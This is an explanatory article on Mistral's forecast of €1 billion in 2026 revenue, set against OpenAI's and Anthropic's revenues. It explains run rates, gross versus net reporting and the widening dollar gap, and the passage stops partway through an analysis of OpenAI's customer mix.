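# Mistral's 2026 revenue forecast compared with the revenues of OpenAI and Anthropic

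## The forecast and the three companies

Mistral is a French company that develops artificial intelligence models and sells them, mostly to companies and governments. In a Bloomberg TV interview at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 22 January 2026, its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said of its revenue, "We should cross a billion by the end of the year." He was referring to €1 billion, then worth about $1.2 billion, according to Le Monde and AFP (2026), in *French AI firm Mistral predicts revenue of €1 billion in 2026*. Mensch added that Mistral would probably spend about as much during the year on chips and related infrastructure. He also said the company was looking at "a few opportunities" for acquisitions, without naming an industry or a country.

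AFP, the French news agency, said in the same report that a billion euros would still put Mistral far behind the American developers OpenAI and Anthropic, and that most of the sector was unprofitable. The summary above Le Monde's version of the report mistakenly called the billion "earnings", a word that usually means profit. Mensch forecast revenue, which is what customers pay before the company subtracts its costs, and made no forecast about profit.

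Even so, the figure was a large increase for Mistral. In September 2025, according to the start-up news site Maddyness, the company reported €300 million in annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its continuing contracts and subscriptions.

### Mistral, OpenAI and Anthropic

Mensch worked at Google's DeepMind laboratory before he set up Mistral in April 2023. His co-founders, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, came from Meta, according to Rojas (2025) in *Does Mistral—the French AI underdog—have what it takes*. From Paris they built models for text, images and computer code, and a chatbot called Le Chat. Mistral now also sells tools with which companies train and run their own versions of its models, and it rents out computing capacity. The company is privately held. It most recently raised money in September 2026, when it took in €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion,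 including the new cash. That was nearly double its valuation of €11.7 billion a year earlier, according to Euronews' *Mistral AI raises record €3 billion in Samsung-led funding round* (2026). South Korea's Samsung Electronics led the round. ASML, a Dutch maker of chip-making machines and a Mistral customer, had led the previous one. Mistral AI's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* lists the other investors, who include the French public investment bank Bpifrance, the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg, American venture capital firms and the American chip designer Nvidia.

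OpenAI is the oldest of the three. A group that included Sam Altman, now its chief executive, and Elon Musk started it in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory in San Francisco. Its chatbot ChatGPT, released in November 2022, made the technology familiar to the public. OpenAI sells subscriptions to ChatGPT and charges companies and software developers to use its models in their products. A nonprofit foundation still controls the business, and Microsoft has been a major investor since 2019. OpenAI is also still privately held, so its valuation rests on what a few investors have agreed to pay. In early November 2026, it reportedly raised $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (EconoTimes, 2026) called that valuation a reduced target,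 meaning that OpenAI had hoped for a higher one.

Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and five others, most of them from OpenAI, founded Anthropic in San Francisco in 2021. Its main product is the model family Claude, which it sells mainly to businesses and software developers. Control of the company depends less on ownership than at most companies. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that obliges it to weigh a stated public purpose against its shareholders' financial interests. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that a company files before it sells shares to the American public, a trust whose members have no financial stake can elect a majority of the board. On most other matters, the seven co-founders together hold 50.1% of the votes, though they own only about 10% of the company, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops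 SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) reported that Anthropic expected Amazon and Google to hold these larger stakes after the share sale, in a class of shares that generally carries no vote. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had warned in June that the public benefit duty might lead some investors to value the shares lower.

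Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The company was worth about $1.5 trillion at the offer price of $83 and roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of the first day, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). By 3 December it was worth close to $2.2 trillion, according to ABC Bourse's *Anthropic s'envole de plus de 9%* (2026).

Mistral's €21 billion valuation is about $25 billion at January's exchange rate. Investors value OpenAI at about 50 times as much, and Anthropic at nearly 90 times. These ratios are a poor guide to the current size of the businesses, because valuations depend on expected future profits and can change quickly. Anthropic's shares rose from roughly $82 in late November to $122 on 3 December, which added some $700 billion to the company's value, more than 25 times Mistral's entire valuation. Revenue changes more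 slowly and is money that customers have agreed to pay, so it is the better basis for comparison, provided that the three companies' figures measure the same thing.

### Terms for sales and for models

Reported revenue figures often do not measure the same thing. *Recognised revenue* is what a company books for a past period under accounting rules. A *run rate*, or annualised revenue, takes sales from a recent short period, often one month, and scales them up to a year, so no one has yet paid the full amount. For a company that is growing quickly, the two can differ widely. A hypothetical company that sells €30 million in January and increases its sales by €5 million each month would sell €85 million in December. Its run rate would then exceed €1 billion, but its recognised revenue for the year would be €690 million. Mensch's statement at Davos could refer to either measure. Annual recurring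 revenue, the measure used for the €300 million figure of September 2025, should in principle count only continuing contracts and subscriptions, but AI companies often use the term loosely for run rate.

*Compute* means the chips and data-centre capacity that a developer needs to train a model and then run it for customers. Training adjusts the billions of numbers inside the model, called parameters or weights, until it performs well. More customers bring in more revenue but also require more compute, which is part of why Mensch gave a figure for chips in the same interview as his figure for sales.

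A *frontier model* is one at or near the highest general capability available at the time. As more capable models are released, a model that was at the frontier a year ago can fall well behind it.

An *open-weight model* is one whose parameters, or weights, users can download and run on their own machines. Many people, including Mensch, call such models "open source", though the developer can keep the training data and training code private. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models private, and customers use those models over the internet, on computers run by the developer or a cloud company. Mistral has made open weights its selling point. Mensch told Rojas that Mistral lets customers install its models on their own infrastructure and keep better control of their data than they could with American competitors. Other companies also publish their weights. At Davos, Mensch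 pointed to Chinese developers and called the idea that China lags behind the United States in AI a "myth", Maddyness reported.

"Open-weight" describes access to a model and "frontier" describes its ability, so a model can be both, one or neither.

### Why a sales forecast drew political attention

A billion euros in revenue is not much for a large European firm, and Mensch's forecast drew attention partly because of when he made it. President Donald Trump wanted to take control of Greenland, a territory of Denmark, and the dispute dominated that week's Davos meeting. It also sharpened an older worry about Europe's dependence on American digital services. On the day of Mensch's interview, Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for digital affairs, said it was important that Europe was "not dependent on one country or one company" in critical fields. The AFP report, republished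 by the Kenyan site Citizen Digital as *French AI firm Mistral expects Ksh.150 billion in 2026 revenue* (2026), included both the forecast and her remark, and suggested that being European might yet prove an advantage for Mistral.

Three weeks later Mensch made the connection himself in an interview with the Financial Times. He said Europe's dependence on American digital services was "excessive and at breaking point" and that Mistral offered models, software and compute "fully independent from U.S. players". PYMNTS's *Mistral Pushes EU AI Freedom as Revenues Top $400 Million* summarised the interview and repeated the newspaper's figure that the European Union relies on foreign companies, most of them American, for more than 80% of its digital services and infrastructure. Mensch had a commercial interest in making this case, and his claim of full independence is a strong one because Nvidia,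 an American company, is a Mistral shareholder.

The other reason is that Europe has few candidates. In early 2025, Rojas described Mistral as the "great European hope" in a field of American giants. By then the German start-up Aleph Alpha, another such hope, had given up building its own large language models and turned to consulting. Sharecast News (2026) called Mistral "widely seen as Europe's main competitor" to OpenAI. In *Mistral*, a TIME profile, Ostrovsky (2026) called it "Europe's AI alternative" and reported that several European governments were customers. In January 2026, the month of the forecast, the French armed forces ministry signed a framework agreement to run Mistral's models on national infrastructure.

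Some of this coverage comes from organisations with ties to Mistral. TIME disclosed that its owner, Marc Benioff, heads Salesforce, whose investment arm holds shares in Mistral. AFP agreed in 2025 to supply its news text to Mistral's chatbot. Neither tie makes the reporting wrong, and the phrase "far behind" came from AFP. Journalists often name Mistral as Europe's alternative, which is evidence of its reputation but only weak evidence of its strength.

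Emmanuel Macron has called Mistral a stroke of "French genius" and made it the standard-bearer of French innovation. FrenchWeb's *MISTRAL veut peser dans l’industrie de l'IA* (2026) alludes to this in its headline, which translates roughly as "Mistral wants to carry weight in the AI industry, and not only in Macron's speeches". Revenue is one of the few numbers outsiders can use to judge that ambition. Supporters of a European AI industry can cite the chief executive's forecast of a billion as evidence that Mistral is a real business with paying customers, while sceptics can compare it with the $17 billion Anthropic took in during the third quarter of 2026 alone.

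The comparison raises the question of whether Europe can have a developer at the frontier if its leading candidate earns so much less than its American rivals. Frontier models need a great deal of compute, and developers pay for it out of sales or with investors' money. Mensch told Rojas that he wanted Mistral to be at the cutting edge over the coming ten years, and the company put "frontier" in the title of its September 2026 funding announcement. In the same announcement, though, Mistral argued that the question of who can build the most powerful model was central to an earlier phase, and that organisations now care more about using AI without giving up control.

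The other question is whether that control amounts to technological independence, which European politicians usually call sovereignty. This is the ability to keep using and changing a technology when a foreign supplier or government withdraws its support. Mistral's own definition has four parts: data that stays inside the customer's organisation, models that the customer can control and adapt, private and predictable compute, and working systems that the customer can audit. None of the four concerns who designs the chips, so buying from Mistral may not make a customer independent of American companies. Whether it would make Europe as a whole independent is a separate question. Low revenue affects independence less directly than it affects the race for the frontier, since a customer could in principle be fully independent with a model well behind the best.

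## How each company counts its revenue

In November 2026 Anthropic reported that its revenue was running at about $81 billion a year. It had booked $17 billion in the third quarter, and less than $5 billion in the whole of 2025. These figures differ so much because they cover different periods and Anthropic was growing very fast. The annual rate it reported in November was more than 17 times its 2025 revenue. Mistral's billion could likewise mean quite different amounts of money, depending on how Mistral counts it.

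### From one month's sales to a yearly rate

The simplest run rate is one month's sales multiplied by 12. A company can use a shorter or longer period if it adjusts the multiplier:

*run rate = sales in the period × (365 ÷ days in the period)*

A 28-day period suits a business that charges by use because it always contains four weekends, when office workers use less software, while a calendar month can contain four or five. Thirteen 28-day periods make 364 days, so the multiplier used to annualize revenue is 13.

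Anthropic earns money both from customers who pay for the amount they use and from customers who pay a fixed subscription. It annualises the two separately. In its registration statement it used usage charges over a rolling 28 days and subscription charges over one month, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Karen Kwok of Reuters Breakingviews had already given the multipliers in May, citing a person familiar with the matter, in a passage that the software blogger Willison (2026) quoted:

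*run rate = 13 × usage charges over the last 28 days + 12 × one month's subscription charges*

A company with $5 million in usage charges and $2 million in subscriptions would therefore have a run rate of $65 million plus $24 million, or $89 million. OpenAI similarly multiplies four weeks of revenue by 13, according to the technology news site The Decoder, citing a report by The Information.

Anthropic filed the registration statement with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on 26 October 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, noted that an amendment of 2 November still left the October run rate blank. About a week later Anthropic filled in the figure of $81 billion. It cautioned that the figure came from internal data that no outsider had verified, and that it was neither a forecast nor revenue under GAAP, the American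 accounting rules. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*, described a "startling one-month surge" and pointed to a warning in the filing that growth might slow sharply. Such a surge has a large effect on a run rate, because the formula projects one month's revenue over a full year.

Anthropic's run rates have nonetheless matched its accounts well. The run rate was $47 billion in late May, according to *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (Patience, 2026), an analysis for the research firm Futurum. Anthropic later reported revenue of $11.555 billion for April to June, which comes to $46 billion over a year.

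Anthropic's run rate was a poor measure of its revenue over a year. The run rate was $9 billion at the end of 2025, but Anthropic booked only $4.585 billion for that year, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*. The quarterly figures in the filings add up to about $35 billion for the twelve months to the end of September 2026, well under half the run rate that Anthropic reported a month later.

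News reports can use "annual recurring revenue" as loosely as AI companies do. *Scoop*, Mills's (2026) Axios report on OpenAI's sales, calls the same number "annual recurring revenue" in one sentence and a "run rate" in another. The distinction matters because a customer who pays by use, unlike one with a continuing contract, can use less. Rijo reported that Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900% in September, meaning that existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as the same customers had a year earlier. Spending that can rise so fast might also fall quickly, so "recurring" overstates how stable it is.

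### Gross and net reporting

Companies often buy AI models through a cloud provider such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google, which sends the bill and keeps part of the payment. If a customer pays $100 this way, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and lists the cloud provider's cut as an expense, the accounting professor Francine McKenna explained in Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026). This method is called gross reporting. OpenAI uses net reporting for some partner sales, which means it records only the portion it keeps.

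When a customer bought OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud, Azure, OpenAI counted only its 20% share of the payment as revenue, according to The Decoder. When a customer bought from OpenAI directly, OpenAI counted the whole payment, even though it owed Microsoft 20% of it. OpenAI's revenue figure is therefore partly net and partly gross. The table applies these terms, which The Information described in March 2026, to a payment of $100.

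| Purchase for $100 | Developer's revenue | Partner's share |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic model through a cloud provider | $100 | The provider's cut, which Anthropic books as a cost |
| OpenAI model through Azure | $20 | $80, which does not appear in OpenAI's accounts |
| OpenAI model from OpenAI directly | $100 | $20 for Microsoft, which OpenAI books as a cost |

Gross reporting makes a company look larger but doesn't change its profit. For example, if a customer pays $100, the cloud partner keeps $20 and the developer spends $50 on running the model, the developer's gross reporting shows revenue of $100, costs of $70 and a profit of $30. Net reporting shows revenue of $80, costs of $50 and the same $30 profit, which raises the profit margin from 30% to 37.5%.

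American accounting rules limit the developers' choice of method by requiring a company to decide whether it is the principal in a sale or an agent for someone else. A bookshop that owns its stock and answers to the customer is a principal, and records the full price of each book. A travel agent who books a room in someone else's hotel records only the commission. McKenna said that for AI sold through a cloud, this depends on who controls the relationship with the client and who is ultimately responsible for delivering the product. Anthropic regards itself as the principal and the cloud companies as its distributors, while OpenAI regards Microsoft as the principal in sales through Azure.

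Both companies' methods comply with GAAP, and the difference does not show that either company is misleading anyone, but it does distort comparisons. Patience wrote in June that gross reporting "inflates headline figures relative to net-reporting peers", and expected the SEC to look closely at Anthropic's classification. Anthropic kept the gross method in its registration statement, according to *Anthropic, First Read* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a newsletter that analyses company filings.

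Anthropic's booked revenue therefore also includes the cloud providers' cut. Using the $17 billion quarter instead of the $81 billion run rate avoids the mismatch in periods, but the quarterly figure is still gross. Estimating Anthropic's net revenue requires knowing how much it sells through each partner and what share each partner keeps. Semafor reported that these shares vary by partnership, which makes it hard for outsiders to compare the two companies on the same basis.

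### OpenAI's $70 billion and $50 billion

On 29 September 2026 Mills reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue had reached almost $70 billion. Nine days later, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) reported a figure of $50 billion.

OpenAI's $70 billion and $50 billion figures differ because they count partner sales differently, not because OpenAI lost customers in between. The $50 billion followed OpenAI's usual method, which leaves out part of those sales. The $70 billion came from information given to investors who had wanted a number they could compare with Anthropic's. It was an attempt to "gross up" OpenAI's revenue by adding the omitted part back.

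OpenAI's $70 billion figure is the better comparison with Anthropic's $81 billion because both include the full price of sales through cloud partners. On that basis, Anthropic was about 16% ahead. Comparing the $81 billion with OpenAI's $50 billion figure gives a lead of 62%, but most of that gap comes from the difference in accounting. Even the 16% is uncertain, because the OpenAI figure is from September and the Anthropic figure is from the end of October, and both companies were growing quickly. The $50 billion figure is better for describing OpenAI alone because it is closer to what OpenAI would report in its own accounts.

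The correction also casts some doubt on OpenAI's growth rate. In September Mills wrote that the run rate had risen by more than 70% since the start of the third quarter, which implies a starting point of about $41 billion. That growth rate is accurate if the earlier figure was also gross, but if it was net, the like-for-like rise was from $41 billion to $50 billion, or a little over 20%. Her October report did not make clear which it was.

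The size of the adjustment gives a rough idea of how much OpenAI sells through partners. If OpenAI counted 20 cents of every dollar of these sales, the missing $20 billion would be the other 80 cents, and customers would have been spending about $25 billion a year on OpenAI's models through partners, more than a third of the $70 billion. In April, a person familiar with the numbers told Semafor that the same adjustment would add as much as $8 billion. The gap between OpenAI's two totals therefore more than doubled in about five months, so an adjustment factor from the spring would be badly out of date by the autumn.

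All these OpenAI figures come from unnamed people, whereas Anthropic's come from a document for which American law makes the company liable if it misleads investors. The cover of that document, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), carries the standard notice that no regulator has ruled on the accuracy of the prospectus, and the quarterly results for 2026 are unaudited. The filing is still much better evidence than a leak, though leaks about this industry have been fairly accurate. In June Patience relayed press reports that Anthropic had taken in $4.8 billion in the first quarter, and the company later filed a figure of $4.731 billion.

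### Two readings of Mensch's billion

The AFP report from Davos presented Mensch's forecast as revenue for 2026, which would mean a billion euros booked between January and December. He could also have meant a run rate that passes a billion euros in December.

Later statements suggest that the January target was a run rate. In his February interview with the Financial Times, Mensch put Mistral's annualised revenue at more than $400 million and said the company was on course for more than $1 billion in annual recurring revenue by the end of the year. When Mistral raised €3 billion in September, its target was still more than $1 billion in recurring revenue by year-end. The February target was in dollars, whereas the January one was in euros. At January's exchange rate $1 billion is about €830 million, so the February target was about a sixth lower even if both were run rates.

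The difference in period matters more than the currency. As an illustration, suppose that Mistral's run rate was exactly $400 million at the start of February and grew by the same percentage each month until it reached $1 billion at the end of December. That requires growth of about 8.7% a month. Each month's sales are one-twelfth of the average run rate during that month:

| Period in 2026 | Run rate at the end of the period | Sales in the period |
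|---|---|---|
| January | $400 million | $32 million |
| February to June | $607 million | $207 million |
| July to December | $1,000 million | $394 million |
| Whole year | $1,000 million | about $630 million |

The January figure is an estimate based on the same growth rate. Under these assumptions, Mistral would reach its target and still book only about $0.63 billion (roughly €530 million) for the year, little more than half the figure in the January headline.

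The year's sales depend on how the run rate grows as well as where it ends. If the run rate rose by the same number of dollars each month, instead of the same percentage, sales would be about $0.67 billion. If it stayed near $400 million until a few large contracts began in December, sales would be closer to $0.4 billion.

Anthropic's 2025 results can be used to check the method because its run rates and booked revenue for that year are both public. Its run rate rose from $1 billion in December 2024 to $9 billion at the end of 2025. Growth by a constant percentage would have produced sales of about $3.6 billion, and growth by a constant dollar amount about $5 billion. Anthropic booked $4.585 billion, between the two estimates. Because the constant-percentage estimate was about a fifth too low, the $0.63 billion figure for Mistral is a rough guide to scale rather than a prediction.

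The January reports that Mistral expected to book €1 billion, or about $1.2 billion, in revenue in 2026 look implausible. Starting February with a run rate of $400 million, the company would have to grow by about 20% every month and finish the year with a run rate of almost $3 billion. If Mensch had expected that, he would hardly have told the Financial Times three weeks later that he was aiming for $1 billion. He could have lowered his expectations in those three weeks, but it is far more likely that he meant a run rate all along and that the reports from Davos wrongly presented it as a year's revenue.

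On that reading, Mistral's $1 billion is comparable to the annualised figures of OpenAI and Anthropic, while the illustration's roughly $0.63 billion is comparable to the revenue the American companies book for the calendar year. Comparing the $1 billion with the $33.2 billion that Anthropic booked in the first nine months of 2026 would make Mistral look relatively larger than it is, because the $1 billion is an annualised rate that Mistral hopes to reach in December.

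### What Mistral has not disclosed

Mistral has not published a formula like Anthropic's, so it is unclear whether its "annual recurring revenue" counts only customers who are already paying or also includes signed contracts that have not yet started. The difference matters because Mistral sells to governments and large industrial firms, where months can pass between signing and the first invoice. If signed contracts count, one signed in December could lift recurring revenue above $1 billion without adding to that year's sales.

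Mistral also has not said whether it reports partner sales gross or net. It sells its models through the big American clouds as well as directly, so it has to choose between the two methods, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. If it reports gross, OpenAI's $70 billion is the right comparison, and if it reports net, the $50 billion is closer. OpenAI's total rose by 40% when it switched methods for its investors. A similar change would matter a good deal to anyone valuing Mistral, but it would not close the gap between sales in the hundreds of millions and sales in the tens of billions.

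Computing capacity raises a similar problem. Mistral rents capacity to customers, but it has not explained how much of its revenue target depends on these rentals or how it accounts for capacity that it leases from another company and rents out again. Suppose it pays $90 million a year for a set of chips and charges a customer $100 million to use them. If Mistral controls the chips and is responsible for the service, it records $100 million in revenue. If it only arranges the deal for the owner, it records $10 million. Either way, it has $10 million left after paying for the chips. A developer could therefore approach a revenue target quickly by renting out hardware, even if demand for its models barely changed.

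Filed accounts would clear up part of this. French companies must submit annual accounts to the registry of their local commercial court, usually within about seven months of the end of the financial year. Mistral's 2025 accounts would have been due in the summer of 2026, yet coverage of its September fundraising still relied on the company's own figure for recurring revenue. Its 2026 accounts are not due until mid-2027 and should show how much revenue it booked in the year Mensch's forecast covers, although accounts for the French parent company alone could leave out sales by foreign subsidiaries.

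## How large the gap is and how it changed during 2026

Until Mistral files accounts for 2026, outsiders can compare all three companies only by run rate. At the start of 2026, OpenAI's run rate was about 50 times Mistral's, and Anthropic's was a little over 20 times. If Mistral reaches its target of $1 billion in December, OpenAI's run rate will still be about 50 times Mistral's, and Anthropic's will be about 80 times.

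### Run rates since the end of 2024

| Date | Mistral | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | – | – | $1 billion |
| February 2025 | about $20 million | – | – |
| September 2025 | €300 million (about $360 million) | – | – |
| End of 2025 | – | about $20 billion | about $9 billion |
| February 2026 | over $400 million | – | $14 billion |
| Early April 2026 | – | – | over $30 billion |
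| May 2026 | – | – | over $47 billion |
| Late July 2026 | – | – | $65 billion |
| Mid-August 2026 | – | over $40 billion | – |
| 30 September 2026 | – | about $50 billion | about $71 billion |
| 31 October 2026 | – | – | about $81 billion |
| 30 November 2026 | – | about $50 billion | – |
| December 2026 (target) | over $1 billion | $70 billion | – |

Mistral's last actual revenue figure, which Mensch gave as "north of $400m", is ten months old. Sharecast News (2026) reported it in February as a twentyfold rise in a year, but most of that rise came early. At January's exchange rate, Mistral had already reached about $360 million by September 2025, so it grew by only about 11% over the next five months, or 2% a month. The true rate may have been higher, because Mensch gave only a minimum and the September figure may have included contracts that were not yet bringing in money. To reach its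 target, Mistral needs to grow by about 8.7% a month from February, roughly four times the pace implied by its own two figures. Mistral AI gave no revenue figure when it announced its September 2026 fundraising, so outsiders cannot tell whether growth has picked up.

OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, published the figure for the end of 2025, but the later figures come from people who spoke anonymously to reporters. PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Revenue Run Rate Tops $40 Billion as IPO Nears* (2026) reported, citing Bloomberg, that the August figure was about double the end-of-2025 figure and that the run rate had grown by more than 20% in July alone. This reduces the doubt about OpenAI's summer growth. If the run rate was about $40 billion at the end of July, it was about $33 billion at the end of June, and it rose about 50% to reach $50 billion by the end of September. That is well below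 the 70% in Axios's September report but more than double the 20% that a mix of accounting methods might have hidden.

Most of the figures for Anthropic come from its own announcements. Willison (2026) listed those from February and April, and the April one confirms the $9 billion for the end of 2025. Ehsan calculated the $71 billion for September and also noted two further cautions in Anthropic's filing: holidays can affect the run rate, and it can include charges to customers whom Anthropic later finds to have broken its usage policies.

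### Revenue booked in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI also have quarterly revenue figures, which are harder to inflate with one good month.

| Revenue in 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $4.7 billion | about $5.7 billion |
| Second quarter | $11.6 billion | $6.7 billion |
| Third quarter | $17.0 billion | $10 billion |
| Nine months | $33.2 billion | about $22.4 billion |

The table uses the third-quarter revenue of $16.956 billion that Anthropic filed. *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports* (Dina, 2026) had earlier given $16.8 billion, based on press accounts of an investor meeting. OpenAI's second- and third-quarter figures come from *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026), which relayed leaks to several newspapers. The same article reported that OpenAI grew 18% in the second quarter, which implies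 first-quarter revenue of about $5.7 billion.

Anthropic's quarterly revenue exceeded OpenAI's for the first time in the second quarter of 2026, though the lead is exaggerated because the two companies account for partner sales differently. Anthropic's first-half revenue rose fourteenfold, from $1.16 billion in 2025 to $16.3 billion in 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*).

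Anthropic booked an average of $122 million a day over the first nine months of 2026. At that rate, it took about ten days to book $1.2 billion, the dollar value of the €1 billion that Mensch forecast for Mistral at Davos. If Mistral instead grows steadily to its target, it would book about $0.63 billion for the year, an amount Anthropic booked in a little over five days.

### The ratios at the start and end of the year

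Mistral published no figure for the end of 2025, so the ratios for the start of 2026 use its February figure of $400 million:

*OpenAI: $20 billion ÷ $0.4 billion = 50*

*Anthropic: $9 billion ÷ $0.4 billion = 22.5*

For the end of the year they use Mistral's target and the latest figure for each rival:

*OpenAI: $50 billion ÷ $1 billion = 50*

*Anthropic: $81 billion ÷ $1 billion = 81*

Anthropic was growing so fast that the measured change in the gap depends on the starting date. By February, when Mensch gave his figure, Anthropic's run rate had reached $14 billion, 35 times Mistral's. Anthropic pulled far ahead during 2026 whichever starting date is used.

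The ratio had fallen in 2025. Anthropic's $1 billion run rate in December 2024 was about 50 times Mistral's two months later, and the ratio more than halved over the following year. It then rose above its earlier level, because Anthropic multiplied its run rate by nine in ten months while Mistral was aiming to multiply its own by two and a half in eleven.

Mistral's $1 billion is the least certain number in these ratios. If Mensch's target was €1 billion, or about $1.2 billion, the year-end ratios fall to 42 for OpenAI and 68 for Anthropic. If Mistral kept growing at only 2% a month after February, it would end the year at about $500 million, and the ratios would rise to 100 and about 160. On the gross basis that Anthropic uses, OpenAI's run rate was almost $70 billion in September, or about 70 times Mistral's target.

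The gap is about as large when measured by booked revenue. If both American companies hold their latest run rates through December, Anthropic would book about $53 billion for 2026 and OpenAI about $35 billion, which are 84 and 55 times Mistral's $0.63 billion.

### Fast growth and a widening gap

Mistral grew faster than Anthropic in percentage terms but fell further behind in dollars. Its run rate rose twentyfold in the year to February 2026, which added $380 million. Anthropic's rose ninefold in 2025, which added $8 billion, so the gap between them widened by about $7.6 billion.

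If Mistral reached its target, both it and OpenAI would multiply their run rates by 2.5 in 2026. OpenAI's run rate would still be 50 times Mistral's, but the difference between them would grow from $19.6 billion to $49 billion.

In general, the difference in dollars shrinks only if the smaller company adds more dollars than the larger one:

*Mistral's growth rate > rival's growth rate × (rival's run rate ÷ Mistral's run rate)*

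The absolute gap between Mistral and its rivals will keep widening unless they almost stop growing. With a ratio of 50, Mistral would have to grow by more than 50% to narrow the gap in a month when OpenAI grew by 1%. With a ratio of 81, it would need more than 81% for each 1% of growth at Anthropic. No company sustains such growth for long. The ratio will narrow if Mistral grows by a higher percentage than they do.

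The absolute gap in revenue is a better guide to what each company can afford to build next year, because developers pay for chips in dollars. The ratio is better for judging whether Mistral is catching up as a business, since an extra billion dollars would double Mistral's run rate and add about 1% to Anthropic's.

### Whether the gap must keep growing

OpenAI's revenue almost stopped growing in the autumn. Its run rate was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below what OpenAI had expected internally, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026).

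OpenAI's year-end target was reportedly $70 billion. Steady growth from $50 billion in September to $70 billion in December would have taken it to about $63 billion by the end of November. $50 billion is 20% below that, so the reported target is consistent with the reported shortfall. This also suggests that the target used OpenAI's usual accounting, unlike the almost $70 billion that Axios reported for September. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Trails Internal Year-End Revenue-Growth Target as 2026 Nears* (2026) noted that the final result was still open, but OpenAI would need to grow by 40% in December to reach the target, about twice the rate it reported for July.

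Three weeks earlier, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times, had described the reverse, with OpenAI regaining momentum through new models, price cuts and AI agents while Anthropic's growth slowed. Quarterly revenue is more reliable than a run rate but less current. The story was a fair account of July to September, but by the time OpenAI gave investors those results on 10 November, its run rate had apparently been flat for weeks, and Anthropic's had jumped by 14% in October.

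The stagnation may not last. The Journal attributed it at least partly to the poor reception of OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6.2, and a better model could reverse it. OpenAI told Forlini that advertising was "scaling rapidly" and that its run rate from business customers had doubled in the third quarter, though that quarter ended before the stagnation began.

When OpenAI's run rate is flat, Mistral's growth narrows the ratio between them much more than the absolute gap. If Mistral was growing steadily towards its target, its run rate rose from about $780 million at the end of September to $920 million at the end of November. OpenAI would have gone from 64 times Mistral's size to 54 times, but the difference between them would have shrunk by only $140 million, out of about $49 billion.

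Anthropic's growth has slowed too, although less clearly. Its quarterly revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third. The revenue it added also fell, from $6.8 billion to $5.4 billion, so a larger base doesn't fully explain the slowdown. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributed it to a temporary decline in the quality of Anthropic's models relative to its rivals', and mentioned claims that customers use less AI in the summer. He expected growth to pick up in the fourth quarter.

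The October jump supports him, but it covers only one month. Between late July and the end of September, Anthropic's run rate grew only about 4.5% a month. The filing warns that growth will slow, possibly sharply, but companies include such warnings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so it is weak evidence of when. Another ninefold rise in ten months would take Anthropic's run rate to more than $700 billion, which is a more persuasive reason to expect a slowdown.

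Even if Anthropic grew by only 4.5% a month, its pace during a weak summer, it would add more than $3.6 billion to a run rate of $81 billion in the first month. That is over three times the entire run rate Mistral hopes to have in December.

A more modest test is whether Mistral could reach a tenth of either rival's size. The table shows the run rate Mistral would need by the end of 2027 and the monthly growth required to get there, assuming that it meets its $1 billion target and that its rivals start 2027 at $50 billion and $81 billion.

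| Rival's growth in 2027 | A tenth of OpenAI | A tenth of Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| None | $5 billion (14% a month) | $8.1 billion (19% a month) |
| 50% | $7.5 billion (18% a month) | $12.2 billion (23% a month) |
| 100% | $10 billion (21% a month) | $16.2 billion (26% a month) |

Anthropic grew this fast in 2025, going from $1 billion to $9 billion, or about 20% a month. That rate would be enough for Mistral to reach a tenth of OpenAI's or Anthropic's revenue if theirs stayed flat. But Mistral's current target for 2026 requires only 8.7% a month. At that rate, and with both rivals still flat, it would reach a tenth of OpenAI's revenue in the summer of 2028 and a tenth of Anthropic's in early 2029. If both rivals grew by 50% a year, the dates would move to the second half of 2029 and the middle of 2030, and Mistral would have to sustain 8.7% a month until then.

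## Who pays Mistral, OpenAI and Anthropic, and for what

OpenAI earns about half its revenue from consumers and half from businesses. Anthropic earns about 80% from businesses, many of which pay for each use of its models, often to write software. Mistral mainly sells to large organisations that want to run AI on machines they control, and it has also begun to rent out computing capacity.

### OpenAI's consumers and businesses

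OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, described its sales in November 2026. 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI第三季度营收预计增长50%，达到100亿美元*, relayed her figures from The Wall Street Journal: between the second and third quarters, sales to businesses doubled and sales to consumers rose 20%, which left the two about equal. OpenAI's total revenue, which rose from $6.7 billion to $10 billion, offers a check on this. If *b* is second-quarter revenue from businesses and *c* is revenue from consumers, in billions of dollars, then:

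*b + c = 6.7*
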